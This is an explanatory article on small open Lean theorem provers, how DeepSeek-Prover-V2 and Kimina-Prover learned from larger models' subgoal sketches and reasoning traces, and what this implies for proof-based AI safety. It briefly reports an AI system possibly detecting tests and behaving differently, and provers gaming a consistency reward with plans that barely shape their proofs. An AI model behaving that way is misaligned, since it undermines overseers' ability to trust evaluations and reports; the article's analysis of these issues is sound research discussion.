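# Small open Lean provers trained on data from larger models, and what they show about provable safety

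## What is a Lean prover, and why would a small one matter for provable safety?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version is Lean 4. A Lean prover is a language model that takes a statement written in Lean and tries to write a proof that Lean will accept. In 2025 three groups released open provers, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek; Kimina-Prover, from the research group Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI; and Goedel-Prover-V2, from a group led from Princeton University. Each comes in more than one size, and the small versions have roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion for the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

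Such a tool also has uses outside mathematics. According to Lean's official textbook, there is no sharp line between verifying mathematics and verifying that a system works correctly. Once someone has described a chip or a program in mathematical terms, showing that it meets its specification is theorem proving. Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to come with proofs that they stay within stated bounds. People or machines would have to write those proofs, and there could be a great many of them.

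### A theorem and its proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem, based on a problem from a 1988 exam for American and Canadian undergraduates:

```
theorem composite_form (m n : ℤ) (hm : 2 ≤ m) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ u v w : ℤ, 0 < u ∧ 0 < v ∧ 0 < w ∧
      m * n = u * v + u * w + v * w + 1 := by
  refine ⟨m - 1, n - 1, 1, ?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that, for all integers m and n of at least 2, there are positive integers u, v and w such that mn = uv + uw + vw + 1. `hm` and `hn` are labels for the two assumptions. Everything after `:= by` is the proof, which consists of tactics. The *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial defines these as instructions to Lean on how to build a proof. Lean keeps a list of goals still open, and a tactic either closes a goal or turns it into other goals.

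The tactic `refine` supplies m − 1, n − 1 and 1 as the values of u, v and w, and each `?_` after them leaves a goal open. Three of the four goals are to show that the values are positive, and the fourth is to prove the equation. `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, closes the first three. `ring`, which does routine algebra, closes the last by confirming that (m − 1)(n − 1) + (m − 1) + (n − 1) + 1 equals mn. Only the `refine` line requires an idea, since the other steps are automated. In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on 640 such problems. It solved only this one, finding a proof with the same three values on the first of ten tries.

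Harder theorems need intermediate claims, and a `have` line states one. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, print a model's plan for an olympiad problem about integers p, q and r with 1 < p < q < r. Its first step is

```
have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

The claim is that p is at least 2, `h₂` is a label for later use, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A file containing `sorry` still runs, with a warning, so a person or a model can outline an argument first and fill the gaps later. In the finished proof, the same line ends in `linarith [h₀.1]`, where `h₀.1` is the assumption that p is greater than 1. Such claims are subgoals, and a prover can work on each one separately as a small theorem. The proof is unfinished while any `sorry` remains. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and it reveals a `sorry` even in an earlier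 result that the theorem uses.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes the final check on a proof. Tactics can be large, complicated and buggy, but each has to output a proof term, a fully spelled-out object in Lean's underlying logic, and the kernel only checks these terms. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not endanger the soundness of the system, because the kernel would reject a faulty term. The logic is also simple enough that other people have written independent kernels, which can check the same proof again. Kernel acceptance establishes that the statement, as written, has a proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs is explicit that Lean cannot determine whether the statement says what somebody meant it to say.

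### How a language model learns to prove

A prover starts as a general language model trained on a lot of text and code, some of it in Lean. DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then went through a fairly simple version of the standard stages of further training. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) report how well the model did after each stage.

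The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developers give the model statements with correct proofs and adjust its parameters to make it more likely to produce those proofs. This takes far more examples than people could write by hand (the V1.5 dataset had about 9.6 million sequences). Expert iteration is one way to get them. The current model attempts a large set of theorems, and Lean checks the attempts, so no human grader is needed. The developers add the accepted proofs to the training set, retrain the model, and have it try again.

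Reinforcement learning uses the same check more directly, giving each attempted proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and training makes proofs more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. GRPO doesn't need a second model to estimate how promising an attempt is.

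Suppose Lean accepts 8 proofs out of 32, and each accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof is 0.75 above it and each rejected one is 0.25 below (GRPO then rescales these differences by the spread within the group). If Lean accepts all 32 or none, every proof is exactly at the average, and the model learns essentially nothing from the theorem, even though the rewards are accurate. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains this limitation. This is why Xin and colleagues kept only about 4,500 theorems for this stage, which their model could already prove some of the time.

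With 128 attempts per problem on a standard test, the V1.5 model solved 29.7% of the problems before supervised fine-tuning, 50.4% after it, and 51.6% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement in this case came from the fine-tuning examples, so the source of such examples matters.

A prover's training data often comes from another model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs can be finished proofs, reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards a proof), lists of subgoals, or new problems to practise on. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, already trained on Lean proofs to which the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder V2 had added natural-language explanations. The provers of 2025 took much more from larger models, each in a different way.

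### Counting successes

Provers rarely get just one try. The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k sampled proofs. If a model has probability p of proving a particular problem on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of getting there within k tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 27.5% for k = 32 attempts and over 99.99% for k = 1,024. A model that fails on a problem in nearly every attempt can therefore still count as having solved it.

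Lean can automatically find a correct proof among many failed attempts, so pass@k measures what a user can get from the model if they pay for the computing. In most other uses of language models, pass@k would overstate the model's usefulness, because someone would still have to find the one good answer among a thousand bad ones. A pass@k score is hard to interpret without knowing k. Ren and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 58.6% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt per problem, 75.6% with 32 and 82.0% with 8,192.

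### The two benchmarks

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, collected 488 formal statements and split them into a validation set and a test set of 244 each. The test set contains:

- 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- 15 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 45 from the American Mathematics Competitions, both contests for school students;
- 130 from MATH, a dataset of exercises in five grades of difficulty (here 70 in algebra and 60 in number theory);
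- 34 other exercises in algebra, number theory and induction.

The problems vary widely in difficulty but cover few subjects. Geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in most formal systems at the time, so Zheng and colleagues concentrated on algebra, number theory and inequalities. The problems generally don't require a prover to define new concepts. Where the original contest asked for an answer ("find all n such that…"), the formal statement usually includes the answer and asks only for a proof that it is right. Zheng and colleagues concede that this is sometimes much easier.

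The best model in the 2021 paper proved 29.2% of the miniF2F test set with eight attempts per problem. In October 2025, *Ax-Prover* (2025) described the benchmark as saturated. miniF2F also has more than one version because people have kept finding mistakes in it. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reported in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that more than half of the problems have formal statements that don't match their natural-language originals, and released a corrected version, miniF2F-v2.

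PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the undergraduate exam that supplied the theorem above, on which the median score is typically zero out of 120. Tsoukalas and colleagues translated the problems by hand, taking about 25 minutes per problem per language, and a second person checked every translation. The largest categories in the first release are algebra (253 problems), analysis (226) and number theory (107). Smaller categories include geometry, linear algebra, abstract algebra, combinatorics, probability and set theory, and some problems belong to several categories. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a tester can either give it to the prover or make the prover find it.

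The total number of Lean problems depends on the version. The 2024 paper had 640, later papers give 644, 658 or 660, and the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* website now lists 672. Scores usually appear as raw counts, so the total matters when comparing them. Ren and colleagues, for example, report 49 problems out of 658 for their largest model alongside older results out of 644. The benchmark is no longer out of reach for AI in general. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that a commercial system had solved all 672 problems by 25 August 2026, correcting 28 faulty statements in the process.

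### Guaranteed safe AI

The connection to safety runs through a proposal from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their complaint about current practice is that testing can turn up failures but cannot show that there are none left. Conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, and a system might even detect that it is under test and behave accordingly. Dalrymple and colleagues want evidence closer to what society already demands for aircraft and nuclear plants, a quantitative guarantee with its assumptions in the open. They build it from three components:

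- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security holes. The world model only has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A more ambitious example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

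The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and it includes ordinary formal proofs. The authors think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Even then, the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. In their example, a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is about 90%.

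Much of the proposal's appeal comes from an asymmetry between finding a proof and checking one. Finding it may take great skill or an enormous search. Checking it takes a short program; Dalrymple and colleagues speak of a few hundred lines of human-written code, and compare the two jobs to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. On this view nobody has to understand the proof, and nobody has to trust whoever found it. (Lean's kernel is this sort of checker, although Lean's own guide advises extra precautions when the author of a proof might be trying to cheat, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.)

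If a proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy, the author can be an AI system. Proving even simple properties of software currently takes highly specialised labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handing much of it to AI systems that fall short of the most dangerous capabilities. They set the threshold for those capabilities at level 4 of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which they describe as roughly human-level intelligence and beyond. They imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, knows little beyond mathematics and computer science, and can only add to a library of proved facts. Such an agent would have little opportunity to seek power. Proof certificates would also help parties who distrust one another, since each could check the same certificate. A small open prover would presumably help further, because a regulator or a rival developer could run it on its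 own machines.

### The inference from small provers to safety

The small provers of 2025 look quite like the agent in that passage, and their scores are high. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.0% of the miniF2F test set, while the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover managed 80.7% on the same allowance. Results like these invite an inference:

1. Small provers match much larger models at proving formal statements.
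2. A proof that passes the check is equally good whoever, or whatever, wrote it.
3. The proofs that provable safety requires are like the proofs on which small provers have shown their ability.
4. Therefore weaker models can do provable-safety work, and can take the place of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their date) in doing it.

The small provers learned partly from other models. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, broke hard theorems into subgoals for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. General-purpose models wrote reasoning traces for Kimina-Prover, and Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from other provers' proofs and from synthetic problems. A correct proof stays correct whatever its author trained on, so this doesn't affect the claim about checking. But if most of the skill came from the teachers, a small model writing safety proofs would depend on work that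 a much stronger model did earlier, and it might be wrong to say that the small model takes the stronger one's place. The stronger model might also be needed again whenever the subject changed, for instance from olympiad inequalities to the behaviour of a piece of software. If the skill came mostly from practice with Lean checking each attempt, a small prover could perhaps learn the new subject without a teacher.

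## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learn from DeepSeek-V3's subgoal decompositions?

In early 2025, general-purpose language models could often explain how to solve a contest problem but struggled to write a complete Lean proof. Small provers wrote short Lean proofs fairly well and with little compute. Ren and colleagues combined the two. DeepSeek-V3 planned each proof and outlined it in Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the details, and the finished proofs became training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a single model meant to do both jobs. Earlier systems had divided the work similarly. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023), a language model turned informal proofs into formal outlines, and automated tools filled the gaps.

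### DeepSeek-V3 writes a sketch

DeepSeek-V3 is prompted to analyse the theorem in ordinary language, split the proof into smaller steps, and translate each step into a Lean statement, leaving out the details. It outputs its reasoning, followed by a Lean theorem whose body is a list of `have` lines, each ending in `sorry`.

Here is a small made-up example. Let a and b be positive real numbers with a + b = 1, and suppose the task is to prove that 4 ≤ 1/(ab). One plan is to show that ab is positive and that it is at most 1/4. Dividing 1 by a positive number no larger than 1/4 then gives at least 4. In Lean, the sketch looks like this:

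```
theorem reciprocal_bound (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hab : a + b = 1) : 4 ≤ 1 / (a * b) := by
  have h₁ : 0 < a * b := by sorry
  have h₂ : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Lean will run this file despite the gaps, but that confirms only that the statements are well formed. Lean would also run it if DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly written `a * b ≤ 1 / 5`, which is false when a and b are both 1/2. A flaw in the plan shows up later, when one of the gaps can't be filled.

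### A 7B prover fills the gaps

The sketch has three gaps: the two subgoals and the last step, which derives the theorem from them. The 7B prover works on each as a theorem in its own right, and it may assume every subgoal that comes earlier in the sketch. Write A for the theorem's assumptions, s₁ to sₙ for the subgoals, G for the goal, and ⊢ for "is enough to prove". The prover then has to establish

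$$A \vdash s_1, \qquad A, s_1 \vdash s_2, \qquad \ldots, \qquad A, s_1, \ldots, s_n \vdash G.$$

Together these give A ⊢ G, the original theorem. Joining the pieces is mechanical, because a script can paste each proof over its `sorry`. For the example, the result could be:

```
theorem reciprocal_bound (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hab : a + b = 1) : 4 ≤ 1 / (a * b) := by
  have h₁ : 0 < a * b := by
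    exact mul_pos ha hb
  have h₂ : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
    have hb' : b = 1 - a := by linarith
    rw [hb']
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 1 / 2)]
  rw [le_div_iff₀ h₁]
  linarith
```

The proof of `h₁` uses a library fact about products of positive numbers. The proof of `h₂` replaces b with 1 − a and uses the fact that (a − 1/2)² is never negative. The last two lines multiply both sides of the goal by ab, which `h₁` allows, and then apply `h₂`.

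Splitting a proof into parts can greatly reduce the search. Suppose the prover closes each of the three gaps on one try in ten, independently. Even if it always follows the right plan, it has to close all three gaps in the same attempt to prove the whole theorem, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. Working on the gaps separately takes about ten attempts each, or 30 in total. Each attempt also takes much less compute with a 7B model than it would with DeepSeek-V3.

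The saving mostly disappears if one gap contains nearly all of the difficulty, and this does seem to happen. Ren and colleagues print a sketch for a problem from the 1974 International Mathematical Olympiad. For positive a, b, c and d, the problem is to show that

$$s = \frac{a}{a+b+d} + \frac{b}{a+b+c} + \frac{c}{b+c+d} + \frac{d}{a+c+d}$$

lies strictly between 1 and 2. The sketch has ten subgoals. Eight of them say that one of the four fractions is positive or that it is less than 1. The other two are 1 < s and s < 2, the two halves of the theorem. The eight easy facts only put s between 0 and 4. To get 1 < s, the natural idea is to enlarge every denominator to a + b + c + d, which makes each fraction smaller and makes the four add up to exactly 1. That idea is nowhere in the subgoals, so the small prover has to find it or get there by brute algebra.

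(Ren and colleagues' diagram labels the gap-filling model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The released model of that name learned from the 671B model's output, which came later, so the label presumably refers to an earlier version.)

### The cold-start examples

Ren and colleagues used the joined proofs for a cold start, a small first round of training that gives a model a way of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. They kept a problem only if the 7B prover had failed to prove it whole and had then proved every one of its subgoals. For each of these problems, they attached the complete Lean proof to the reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had used to work out the decomposition. Each training example therefore contains a theorem, an informal argument and a plan, and ends with a proof that follows the plan.

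This produced hundreds of examples, compared with the millions of sequences used to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. A model can't learn much new mathematics from a few hundred proofs, but it can learn to plan before it starts writing Lean. The filter also selects for problems where planning made a difference. The a + b = 1 problem would almost certainly not have qualified, since a 7B prover can solve it without splitting it into subgoals.

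The filter checks only that DeepSeek-V3's plan can be turned into a proof. It doesn't check the informal reasoning, because Lean only checks code. An example from the finished 671B model shows that a valid proof can accompany faulty informal reasoning. The olympiad problem quoted earlier, about integers 1 < p < q < r, asks for all cases in which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The model calls the quotient k and works through the possible values. For k = 3 and p = 3, it arrives at the equation (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, but the right-hand side should be 20. The model concludes that this case has no solutions, which is true because the left-hand side is at least 72. Its Lean proof handles the case in a different way, so the error doesn't affect the proof.

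### Subgoals as practice problems

DeepSeek-V3's sketches had a second use, as a source of new theorems to practise on. A prover learns nothing from a theorem that defeats it every time, but the subgoals are usually easier, so some attempts at those succeed. Ren and colleagues cut two kinds of practice statement from each sketch. The simpler kind keeps the theorem's assumptions and replaces its goal with the subgoal:

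```
lemma product_bound (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hab : a + b = 1) : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  sorry
```

The other kind also adds the earlier subgoals as premises:

```
lemma product_bound' (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hab : a + b = 1) (h₁ : 0 < a * b) : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  sorry
```

The extra premise doesn't help here, because the proof of `h₂` above never uses `h₁`. In other cases, such premises make the proof much shorter. One of Ren and colleagues' own examples is the theorem that n² ≤ n! for every integer n ≥ 4. DeepSeek-V3 splits the proof into a base case (n = 4), an inductive step (if the inequality holds for k, it holds for k + 1) and a final subgoal that is essentially the theorem itself. With the first two subgoals as premises, the prover can prove the final one in a few lines that apply them in turn, instead of having to produce the entire induction.

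Filling gaps requires the version with premises, since a later step may depend on an earlier one. Training used both versions, which seems sensible because the model practices using earlier results as well as proving statements from scratch. But the *deepseek prover v2 overview*, a short independent summary, notes that the paper has no experiment separating the effects of the two versions.

The practice statements went into a curriculum, a sequence of training problems that gets harder as the model improves. Training began with expert iteration, and each round focused on problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. These problems came from existing open datasets, autoformalisation (automatic translation of informal problems into Lean) and the sketches. During this stage the prover wrote only Lean code, without reasoning first, because short outputs make each round faster. Another 2025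 prover, STP, gets its easier problems by inventing conjectures related to the theorems it is trying to prove. DeepSeek's approach is more direct, since every practice statement is a proposed step in the proof of a particular hard theorem.

### Training the 671B model

The large prover started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the general model from which DeepSeek had also made DeepSeek-V3, so teacher and student were the same size. Supervised fine-tuning trained the student on the plain Lean proofs from expert iteration and on the cold-start examples, which included DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. As a result, the model has two modes. Depending on the prompt, it either writes the proof straight away or first writes an analysis, a plan and a sketch with `sorry` in the gaps.

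Ren and colleagues then improved the reasoning mode through reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof. Each iteration sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, for a total of 8,192. As DeepSeek had done for V1.5, they chose theorems that were hard but solvable for the fine-tuned model.

During this stage, the model would write a plan with a list of subgoals and then a proof with a different structure. Checking proofs with Lean didn't discourage this, because an accepted proof earned the full reward whether or not it followed the plan. Over time, the plans could stop affecting the proofs. So in the early steps of training, Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward, which penalised proofs that left out any of the planned `have` statements. In the example above, a proof that skipped `h₂` would have been penalised even if it was correct. They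 report that this improved accuracy, especially on complicated, multi-step theorems. They give no figures for training without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The olympiad proof about p, q and r shows that a model can satisfy the consistency reward, which favors proofs that include every planned step, even when its plan isn't much use. The model's plan has four subgoals, and all four appear in the final proof, in order. But the first three are only the bounds p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, and the fourth is the theorem's full conclusion. Nearly all of the very long Lean proof goes toward proving that fourth subgoal.

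### Making the 7B model

The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from the decompositions less directly. DeepSeek started with the 7-billion-parameter base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and extended this limit to 32,768. The longer limit was necessary because, in reasoning mode, the 671B model writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt on miniF2F, and the finished 7B model writes about 4,490.

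DeepSeek then fine-tuned the 7B model on rollouts from the 671B model's reinforcement learning. These are the attempts the larger model wrote during training, including its analysis, plan, sketch and proof. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the 7B model on the plain proofs from expert iteration, so it too has a mode without reasoning. It then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning as the 671B model, with Lean checking the smaller model's attempts.

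The released 7B model therefore learned DeepSeek-V3's way of decomposing proofs indirectly. The 671B prover learned it from a few hundred cold-start examples, reinforcement learning then changed it, and the 7B model was trained on the 671B prover's rollouts. The 671B prover also learned from a smaller model, since a 7B prover wrote the Lean code in the cold-start examples, apart from the sketches.

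### What the 671B model could prove

Ren and colleagues tested both modes of the 671B model on the miniF2F test set:

| Attempts per problem | Proof only | Reasoning, then proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

With a single attempt, the two modes score almost the same. The gap grows with more attempts, perhaps because a model that reasons first tries a wider range of approaches. The extra text doesn't explain the gap, even though reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long. Going by average lengths, 32 attempts with reasoning use about 216,000 tokens per problem, around a thirtieth of the roughly 6.2 million used by 8,192 attempts without it, yet they score higher. This is the paper's best evidence that the planning is useful, but it isn't a clean test of DeepSeek-V3's contribution, because reinforcement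 learning had also improved the reasoning mode.

The 88.9% is 217 of 244 problems. The model proved all 70 algebra exercises from the MATH dataset and 58 of its 60 number theory exercises, but only 10 of the 20 olympiad problems. It failed on 10 of the 45 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but on only one of the 15 from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

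Undergraduate mathematics was more difficult. On the test portion of ProofNet, 186 theorems from university textbooks, the model reached 37.1% with 1,024 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench it solved 49 of 658 problems with the same number of attempts, compared with 16 without reasoning. *Goedel-Prover-V2* later gave the total as 47, probably because of outside checking. In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked DeepSeek to have its Putnam proofs verified, after users had found that two published ones from the 7B model were invalid. He made the request in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum. George Tsoukalas, of the PutnamBench team, replied that he had received the proofs and would need time to check them all.

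Ren and colleagues compared the 671B prover with its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, on 15 algebra and number theory problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The prover worked on versions they had formalised and proved 6 of them, with 512 attempts at each. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, working in ordinary language, found the right answer to 8 by majority vote over 16 tries. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is closing fast. The two scores are hard to compare because the prover was given the answers and had to justify every step, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers but could get credit despite a flawed argument. A difference of two problems out of 15 also doesn't mean much.

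### The 90.2% result on the validation set

Ren and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 as planner and the 7B model as prover together proved 220 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's validation set, or 90.2%, over the course of the curriculum. They describe this as nearly matching the 671B model's 91.0%. If a small prover with a good planner really did as well as a prover almost a hundred times its size, that would be important for anyone hoping to use small models.

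The two figures don't support that comparison, because Ren and colleagues ran the 671B model only on the 24 problems that the pair had left unsolved. It proved two of them, with up to 8,192 attempts at each problem, which brought the combined total to 222, or 91.0%. That total couldn't have been lower than the pair's 90.2%, and it doesn't show how the 671B model would have done alone on the whole set.

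The validation problems were also training material. The curriculum focused on the harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 broke them into subgoals, the 7B model trained on those subgoals, and it retried the unsolved problems over many rounds. So 90.2% is the share of a fixed list that the system had proved by the end of this process, with no stated limit on attempts. The test set scores above instead measure performance on problems set aside for evaluation.

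One of the 220 proofs was also unfinished. Lean users found that it relied on a tactic that had left a gap, and that a bug in DeepSeek's version of Lean had hidden the warning. Rute expected the correction to lower DeepSeek's miniF2F total by only one problem, to 219, or 89.8%. The other proofs are still valid even though the model practised on their subgoals first, and practising this way may be ideal for someone with a fixed list of theorems to prove. But 90% is probably too high as a forecast of how often DeepSeek-V3 and a 7B prover would succeed on theorems they hadn't practised for.

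## How did Kimina-Prover learn from reasoning traces written by general models?

Numina and Moonshot AI, the makers of Kimina-Prover, started from problems that already had an informal solution and a complete Lean proof, and had a general model write the reasoning that leads from one to the other. The general model didn't have to find or even outline a proof. DeepSeek, by contrast, started from a theorem, had DeepSeek-V3 write a plan, and then looked for a proof that fitted the plan.

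### Reasoning written after the proof

Human experts had written many of the Lean proofs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in February 2025, wrote the missing reasoning. This gave the team about 20,000 examples for the cold start, compared with the hundreds DeepSeek had used. The team tried several models for this job and found that "only Claude's performance is satisfying", according to *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the technical report on the model's first version.

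Explaining a finished proof is easier than finding one, but the explanation has to match the code. A model that reads Lean poorly would presumably write plausible commentary that has little to do with the tactics below it, and a student model trained on that commentary would learn to ignore its own reasoning.

A student model that imitates good examples learns how to turn an informal argument into Lean. People wrote much of the Lean in those examples, which may have shaped the finished model's style. Its proofs rely heavily on `have` statements. In *Kimina Prover Preview*, a forum thread that Baksys (2025) started, a Lean user asked whether the team had pushed the model to use them. Zhengying Liu, a team member, answered that the habit arose spontaneously in training, but that the model had probably picked up the human style from the annotated data. DeepSeek's prover, by contrast, got its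 `have` statements from a general model's sketches.

### Lean inside the reasoning

The team wanted reasoning that mixes ordinary language with pieces of Lean code, an arrangement they call the formal reasoning pattern. The model first writes a thinking block, in which informal remarks alternate with short Lean snippets, and then the complete proof. For the earlier theorem about positive numbers a and b with a + b = 1, a made-up thinking block could look like this:

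```
Both numbers are positive, so their product is too.

    have h₁ : 0 < a * b := by
      exact mul_pos ha hb

Since b = 1 - a, the product is a(1 - a), which peaks at a = 1/2.

    have h₂ : a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
      have hb' : b = 1 - a := by linarith
      rw [hb']
      nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 1 / 2)]

Dividing 1 by a positive number no larger than 1/4 gives at least 4.
```

The snippets have to cover at least 60% of the final code. Six of the full proof's eight lines after the theorem statement appear above, so the coverage is 75% when counted by lines. A thinking block with snippets for only `h₁` would cover two of the eight lines and fail. The rule doesn't limit how many snippets the model may try and abandon, so the reasoning can include dead ends.

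Like DeepSeek's consistency reward, this rule keeps the reasoning and the proof connected, but it covers tactics as well as subgoals. Neither method checks whether the informal remarks are true.

The pattern also replaces a search program. Many earlier provers proposed one tactic at a time, while separate software kept track of the branches and chose which to extend. In the talk *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Numina co-founder Li (2025) describes the aim as flattening such a search into a single line of reasoning. The model writes out a step, drops it if it looks wrong, and tries another. Lean does not run the snippets along the way, so the model has to predict whether each one would work.

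Claude's examples showed the student model how to combine reasoning with Lean, but they were probably not ideal for teaching it to think at length about a problem it had not yet solved. Claude was given the finished proof, so its reasoning had little need for hesitation or backtracking. The team therefore added reasoning by Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI's own general reasoning model, on mathematics problems in ordinary language. Li says this data was meant to improve reflection during reinforcement learning, meaning that the model should check its own steps and revise them.

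### Problems to practise on

Reinforcement learning needs formal statements but not proofs, since the model being trained writes the proofs itself. To get the statements, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter autoformaliser to translate problems into Lean from NuminaMath 1.5, a large collection of contest and school mathematics. The autoformaliser often changed a problem's meaning, which Lean can't detect, so the team used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to check that the translations matched the original problems. They also used it to rate the problems' difficulty.

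DeepSeek-Prover, an earlier prover, helped remove false statements, which a prover can identify by proving their negations. Removing them saves a good deal of compute, because no attempt to prove them can earn a reward.

The team also removed the miniF2F test problems from the training set. Jia Li explained in Baksys's thread that they did this in two passes, once by looking for runs of 13 matching words or symbols and once by matching the contest, year and problem number. The second pass was necessary because the same contest problem can appear in different wordings. Both passes filtered only the training prompts, so they could not remove solutions in the web data used to train the base model.

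### Reinforcement learning with one bit of feedback

The student was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba. Each round of reinforcement learning used 1,000 problems and sampled 8 attempts at each. DeepSeek had sampled about as many proofs per iteration, but with 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems. Kimina's rounds covered more problems, but its model was less likely to solve a hard one at least once. If a model proves a theorem on one try in 20, it has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts, and about a four-in-five chance in 32.

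The training objective comes from Kimi k1.5. For each attempt, it compares two quantities:

- how far the attempt's reward is above or below a baseline, which does the job of the group average in GRPO;
- how much more or less probable the new version of the model makes that attempt than the old version did, measured as the logarithm of the ratio and multiplied by a constant.

The loss is the squared difference between them, so an accepted proof should become more probable by a specific amount, and training penalises increases that are too large or too small. A larger constant makes the required changes smaller, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

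The team then weakened the effect of failures by randomly dropping half of the negative samples. Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts and the baseline is the average reward. The total upward and downward pushes are then both 1.5, but dropping three of the six rejected attempts reduces the downward push to 0.75. Li lists dropping these samples as a protection against "format collapse", in which the model stops following the reasoning pattern. A penalty makes one output less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it, so the model may drift towards malformed text.

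A format filter offers more direct protection, but a valid proof that fails it receives no reward. Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), which presents a simplified public version of the training system, lists the full system's checks. An output needs exactly one thinking block and one block of final code. The filter rejects outputs that repeat lines of reasoning, contain too few tactics in the thinking block, or have too little overlap between those tactics and the final proof. It also limits the share of comments, which stops the model from filling the required blocks with text that adds nothing to the proof.

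Lean returns detailed error messages, but the preview model never received them. Baksys confirmed that training used only the final verdict on each proof and discarded the message and line number. The Numina & Kimi Team's *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the project's code page, adds that testing worked the same way. The model could write up to about 32,000 tokens of reasoning and proof, but it could not run any of the code while writing.

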